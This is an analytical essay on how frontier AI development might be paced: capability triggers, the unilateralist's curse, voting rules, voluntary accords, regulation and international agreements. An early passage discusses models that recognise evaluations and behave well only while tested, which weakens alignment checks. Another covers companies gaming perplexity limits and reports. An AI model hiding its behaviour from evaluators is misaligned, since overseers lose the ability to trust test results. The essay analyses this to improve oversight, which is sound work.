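Any test can become too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR's time horizon, for instance, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. By May 2026 METR regarded values above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks, because the best models completed too many of them. Developers could not have reliably told whether a model had reached a trigger set at 24 hours. In June METR gave three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't regard the figures as robust. If a limit had fallen between the lowest and the highest, an optimist and a pessimist could each have picked the reading that suited them. Developers can avoid this by deciding in advance how to treat multiple readings, for example by pausing if any one of them exceeds the limit.

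Using several measures helps less than it seems to if they share the same faults. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes this point about the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Both showed faster progress from 2024, but a common artefact in the underlying tests could have produced the apparent acceleration in both.

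Models that recognise tests pose a more serious problem. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating or training them, and present methods of checking their alignment to get worse. Suppose half of the dangerous systems that the strong test would have caught now recognise the test and behave well. The test then flags only 40% of dangerous systems. A warning still raises the optimist's estimate above the threshold, to 14%. But a clean result lowers the pessimist's estimate only to 21%, so the pessimist no longer has a reason to accept it. If neither developer knows that models are hiding their behaviour, both will wrongly continue to treat a clean result as reassuring.

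Perplexity is less exposed to this problem, because it measures how well a model predicts ordinary text instead of how it behaves in a staged situation. But it is easier for developers to manipulate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that would therefore predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared. If that affected 1% of tokens and added 10 to the loss on each, the average loss would rise by 0.1, and a model that should have scored 0.66 would score 0.76.

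Larsen and colleagues still consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they think it would do some good as part of a larger system. Davidmanheim likewise expects it to resist gaming better than most alternatives, short of deliberate sabotage. Zach Stein-Perlman disagreed in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. His deeper objection was that a limit on finished models lets companies keep discovering better training methods, so they could jump ahead as soon as the limit ended. He would rather cap computing power. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz preferred limiting perplexity because much of the recent acceleration comes from using the same computing power more efficiently. Each limit covers a gap in the other, which favours combining them.

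Companies can also follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with a California law, separate from the policy it follows. A numerical trigger is harder to game than a report, provided that someone outside the company takes the measurement.

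Even with a perfect measure, developers would have to choose a cut-off, and that choice depends on their risk estimates. Suppose the strong test produces a score, and the optimist at 2% and the pessimist at 30% must decide how high a score counts as a warning. A stricter cut-off catches more dangerous systems but also stops more safe ones. The table gives each developer's expected value if the run goes ahead only when there is no warning, again with b = 1 and L = 9.

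| Cut-off | Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems stopped | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 40% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Loose | 50% | 1% | 0.88 | −0.66 |
| No trigger, run goes ahead | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | −2.00 |

The developers still disagree, but less sharply. Without a trigger they want opposite things, while here both prefer the middle cut-off to having no trigger. The optimist likes the middle cut-off best, and the pessimist likes the strict one best. The optimist has the stronger bargaining position because it would rather have no trigger than the strict one, and it can apply the middle cut-off on its own. Unless the pessimist can offer something in return, such as its own restraint, the cut-off will probably end up where the optimist wants it.

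## Moving the decision from each developer to a group or the law

The optimist has this bargaining power because each developer decides for itself. To remove it, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". An agent who wants what is best for everyone, and who could take or block a step alone, should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse across the group. Under their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", the agent can still believe that the step is good.

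### Rules for deciding together

The simplest way to follow the principle is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, wherever the curse would disappear if everyone did so. These institutions don't need legal force. In the early 2000s, for example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that was easy to misuse, after two studies that some people thought could help people develop biological weapons. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped to lift the curse.

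Where no suitable institution exists, they suggest that agents press for a majority vote among everyone able to take the step and abide by the result. If a vote is impractical, an agent can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority in favour.

An imagined vote requires no communication, but it works only if the more optimistic developers realise that others are less optimistic. In the opening case, the developer that put the risk at 3% would go ahead if it assumed that its rivals had similar estimates, but would hold back if it knew that they put the risk at 12% or more. AI developers discuss risk in public, so they have some basis for predicting one another's votes, although few publish estimates for a particular run.

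Bostrom and colleagues also consider a deliberately arbitrary rule, under which the tallest agent decides and the others do nothing. They compare these rules for five agents with independent errors. The table, calculated from their assumptions, shows the results when a bad step is worth −1 and a good step +1. The last column is the average gain if both kinds of step are equally common, so perfect knowledge would give an average gain of 0.5.

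| How five agents decide | Bad step taken | Good step missed | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above 0 | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% | 0.34 |
| Each acts on any estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 5% | 0.43 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |
| All pool their information | 1% | 1% | 0.49 |

Letting the tallest agent decide cuts the chance of a bad step from 58% to 16%. The rule works because height is unrelated to optimism, even though it is also unrelated to good judgement. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend the rule, since few people would accept it and it gives no protection if the tallest agent is biased.

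A majority vote does better because it in effect uses the median estimate, which one extreme opinion cannot move. In the opening case the median is 15%, and the developers would reject the run by four votes to one. The advantage shrinks when developers tend to make the same errors, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, a majority vote lowers the chance of a bad step only from 33% to about 13%.

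### Who should vote

A vote among the companies able to do a training run leaves out people who could have become able to do it but judged it too dangerous. Suppose three companies can do the run and estimate the risk at 4%, 8% and 20%. If each votes for the run only when its estimate is below 10%, they approve it two to one. If four research groups that gave up such work, with estimates between 15% and 30%, also voted, the run would be rejected five to two. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem, but note that the group of agents able to act is at least often easy to identify.

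They also consider a vote by everyone the step would affect. In their example, two of the three agents able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions of people affected are against. The public might disagree with developers even when it accepts their risk estimates, because it has different stakes. Suppose everyone puts the risk of a run at 7%, but the companies would accept up to 10% and the public only 5%, because the public would receive less of the gain. The companies could then approve the run unanimously, and the public would be right to object, even though nobody's estimate was wrong.

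In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's role in particular. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A leading company has an interest in any limit that keeps its rivals where they are. This is a reason for others to choose the limit, though it doesn't show that the limit Amodei wanted was wrong.

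A wider vote is weakened by how little most voters know about any particular model. Bostrom and colleagues mention restricting the vote to people competent to judge the step. In practice, a legislature could set the acceptable risk according to public values, while an agency with technical expertise measures the risk a model poses.

Some companies might want to vote without accepting the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a geoengineering project that each could carry out. One of the nations intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding that nation from the vote, since it isn't giving up some of its freedom as the others are. Exclusion may encourage nations to comply, but it doesn't stop a determined one from carrying out the project.

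### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes created a group procedure where none existed. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines setting conditions for further research.

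The microbiologists' agreement covered a specific question and led to a meeting within a year. They didn't have to agree on how dangerous the research was, only that they should discuss it before going on. AI developers could likewise pause until a set date or review. But in 2026 the leaders of Meta and Nvidia rejected a slowdown, so the industry lacked even the limited consensus the microbiologists started with.

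AI developers also have stronger incentives to break a pause than scientists had to break the moratorium. A scientist who secretly broke it could have won little credit without publishing the results and exposing the breach. A company can secretly train a model and use it to write code or improve the next model. It also has investors and customers who may leave during a pause.

Asilomar shows that competing researchers can voluntarily halt their work, but it is only one success, and the leading AI companies carried on despite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

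### Hold-outs and vetoes

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because one agent that underestimates a step's value can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect a sincere judgement about the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

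For AI, the effect of a unanimity rule depends on what needs everyone's consent. If all five developers must agree before any of them pauses, one optimist can prevent a pause. If all five must agree before any of them starts a run, the most pessimistic developer decides whether it goes ahead. The table shows these two extremes and the rules between them, again for steps worth −1 and +1.

| Approvals needed to start a run | Bad step taken | Good step missed |
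|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

If good and bad steps are equally common and equally important, a simple majority makes the fewest mistakes. If taking a bad step does nine times as much harm as missing a good one, as in the opening case, requiring four approvals is better. Giving every developer a veto is best only when a bad step does more than about 150 times as much harm. Someone thinking of human extinction might well accept that ratio, while someone who expects AI to cure major diseases soon might not. Developers choosing a voting rule would therefore face part of the same disagreement that the vote was meant to settle.

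These figures assume that developers vote honestly. A developer whose consent is essential could instead refuse until the others offer better terms, such as permission to catch up first. Zuckerberg may have refused in September 2026 because he sincerely judged that Meta could slow itself when necessary. Whatever his reason, a voluntary pause that needed every leading company would have failed, whereas a law can bind a company that refuses.

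### The case for acting alone

People who broke with the majority have often done much good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, lists Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It also notes that the 2013 version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper considered whether the principle would have required Galileo to obey the Church. The essay mainly argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to the threat of prison, so another general rule against independent action would hold back progress. It recommends that opponents of a dangerous step argue from its specific harms instead.

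Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would probably have voted against doing so. They reply that unilateral action may look better in hindsight than it was, because people remember its successes better than its failures. In Ellsberg's case, a vote that included outsiders might have supported him. They also argue that the curse could have done good overall in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, but the same tendency would do harm in a field with little deference left.

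The essay is persuasive about fields where mistakes are small or reversible. Armstrong similarly observes that a market economy depends on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. But the essay's claim about existing pressure to conform fits AI developers poorly. Investors and rivals push a company towards the next training run, and a chief executive who starts one faces no prison sentence or social disgrace. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, on the expectation that people already understand the dangers, but AI developers disagree about how dangerous their technology is.

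Some of the essay's heroes also acted by holding back. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not treat it as an attack. A company that delays its own model, as Anthropic did in November, or a researcher who resigns is more like Petrov than like an optimist who starts a training run. The principle of conformity would restrict such a company or researcher only if their refusal blocked a step that everyone else could not take without them.

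Commenters on the essay suggested a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." When members of a group form their own estimates, their errors are more independent, so a vote among them is more accurate. One commenter added that technologies increasingly have global and irreversible effects, which makes past experience with mavericks a weaker guide.

### A voluntary accord and shared standards

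On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

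The accord could expose careless work, but it leaves each company to decide whether to proceed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended but don't decide whether it should start a run, so an optimistic company with excellent controls could still set the pace for everyone. Zuckerberg, who had rejected an industry slowdown two weeks earlier, welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step".

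OpenAI's proposal of 30 November goes further by linking permission to build more capable models to industry-wide safeguards. According to UA.News, OpenAI's leaders argued that without common standards, a careful company would lose out to less careful ones. But they named no enforcer, so the standards could not stop a developer from racing while its rivals pause.

Companies that agreed to slow down might also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If five labs each promised to train one new model a year instead of two, customers could end up paying more for older models, much as they would under a cartel. ABC News reported that Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is plausible for measures each company takes on its own, such as admitting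 outside evaluators, but less clear for a joint limit on the pace of development. Amodei wanted the government to help companies coordinate. If a law set the limit, companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another.

### The legal powers Amodei asked for

Amodei welcomed the accord, but argued that the public is in danger if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments. In June he had asked for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he also asked that companies be required to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors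 do. A regulator would also enforce his waiting period and his limit on models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

Such a regulator would replace the most optimistic developer's judgement with a single official one. In the five-agent model, a bad step would then happen only if both the regulator and at least one developer mistook it for a good one. If the regulator is as accurate as a developer and its errors are independent of the developers' errors, the chance of a bad step falls from 58% to 9%, but the regulator would also wrongly block 16% of good steps. If the regulator relied on the companies' own tests, it would share many of their errors, and the chance of a bad step could rise as high as 16%.

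Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked this reliance on one judge. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the regulator a single point of failure and complained that Amodei had much to say about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials. Bostrom and colleagues found the same weakness in letting the tallest member of a group decide. Appeals, published reasons and a panel in place of a single official would reduce this weakness but slow decisions somewhat. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, accepts the concentration of power in its own proposal, under which private auditors could help with the checking but only the government would impose binding consequences.

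Other critics thought the powers were too weak. thezvi points out that the leading labs already test their models before release, and doubts that testing and auditing would have much force. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Under a ban, regulators would not have to judge the risk of each run above the limit, but they would still have to decide which systems were too powerful to control.

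### The charge of regulatory capture

In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, and in August 2026 he made the charge more specific. He compared Amodei's vision of federal oversight to a "DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices known for long queues. He said models would wait in line for their tests, China would win, and the system would become "pure regulatory capture". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to the company, quotes these remarks. It also quotes Sacks saying in 2025 that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that people had hyped it beyond the evidence. His objection therefore rests partly on a low estimate of the risk, and someone with a higher estimate could accept the delays.

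Regulatory capture could either weaken the unilateralist's curse or restore it. If large companies wrote rules that kept newcomers out, fewer developers could act. Going from five developers to two lowers the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 from 58% to 29%, although the rules would be unfair to the excluded companies. If instead the companies persuaded the regulator to approve whatever they wanted, the most optimistic of them would again determine whether a step was taken. Armstrong advises companies not to rely on regulation with a known flaw such as capture, and to take responsibility for the dangers themselves.

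Parts of Amodei's proposal fit poorly with the charge. He wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they had followed the rules. A company seeking protection from the law would be unlikely to ask for either. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already argued that federal law should override state law only in a "surgical" way. But the draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden parts of a state safety law, so critics have reason to judge the company by the bills it promotes. Even if Anthropic is sincere, it might benefit from rules that raise its rivals' costs. Legislators can test for this by asking whether a rule would still reduce risk if a different company were leading.

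Congress would also have to pass the rules. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and he could veto a bill, which would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to become law. Each of these hurdles makes it more likely that every developer will keep deciding for itself.

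### When governments disagree

A national law binds only the developers within its reach. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone defers to national laws, the curse may return among nations, because the government that judges a step most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If four governments each decide whether to permit a training run worth −1, and each is as accurate as a single agent in the model, there is a 50% chance that at least one permits it. If each government instead follows a majority vote of five independent experts, the chance falls to 12%. Better national decisions therefore help even without a treaty when governments make honest errors, but not when a government permits the run because it cares more about getting ahead.

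Fear of other countries can also make a worried government more permissive. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up. Amodei answered partly by asking Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres. Those measures would limit which countries can act, whatever their governments believe about the risk. They would give American companies more room to slow down, but they might also make China less willing to negotiate. The room is limited in any case. Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

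Armstrong was more hopeful about international agreements in general. He observed that in negotiations over pollution, governments bargain slowly until every powerful country accepts the result, at least grudgingly, and the few weaker objectors have to go along. Other countries could overrule a permissive government with no capable developers in this way, but they could not overrule the United States or China, so either of those two can hold out.

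Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements with rival states by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most achievable. He thought testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still, and he compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Of these, only the speed limit would directly restrict how fast the most permissive government could let its developers move.
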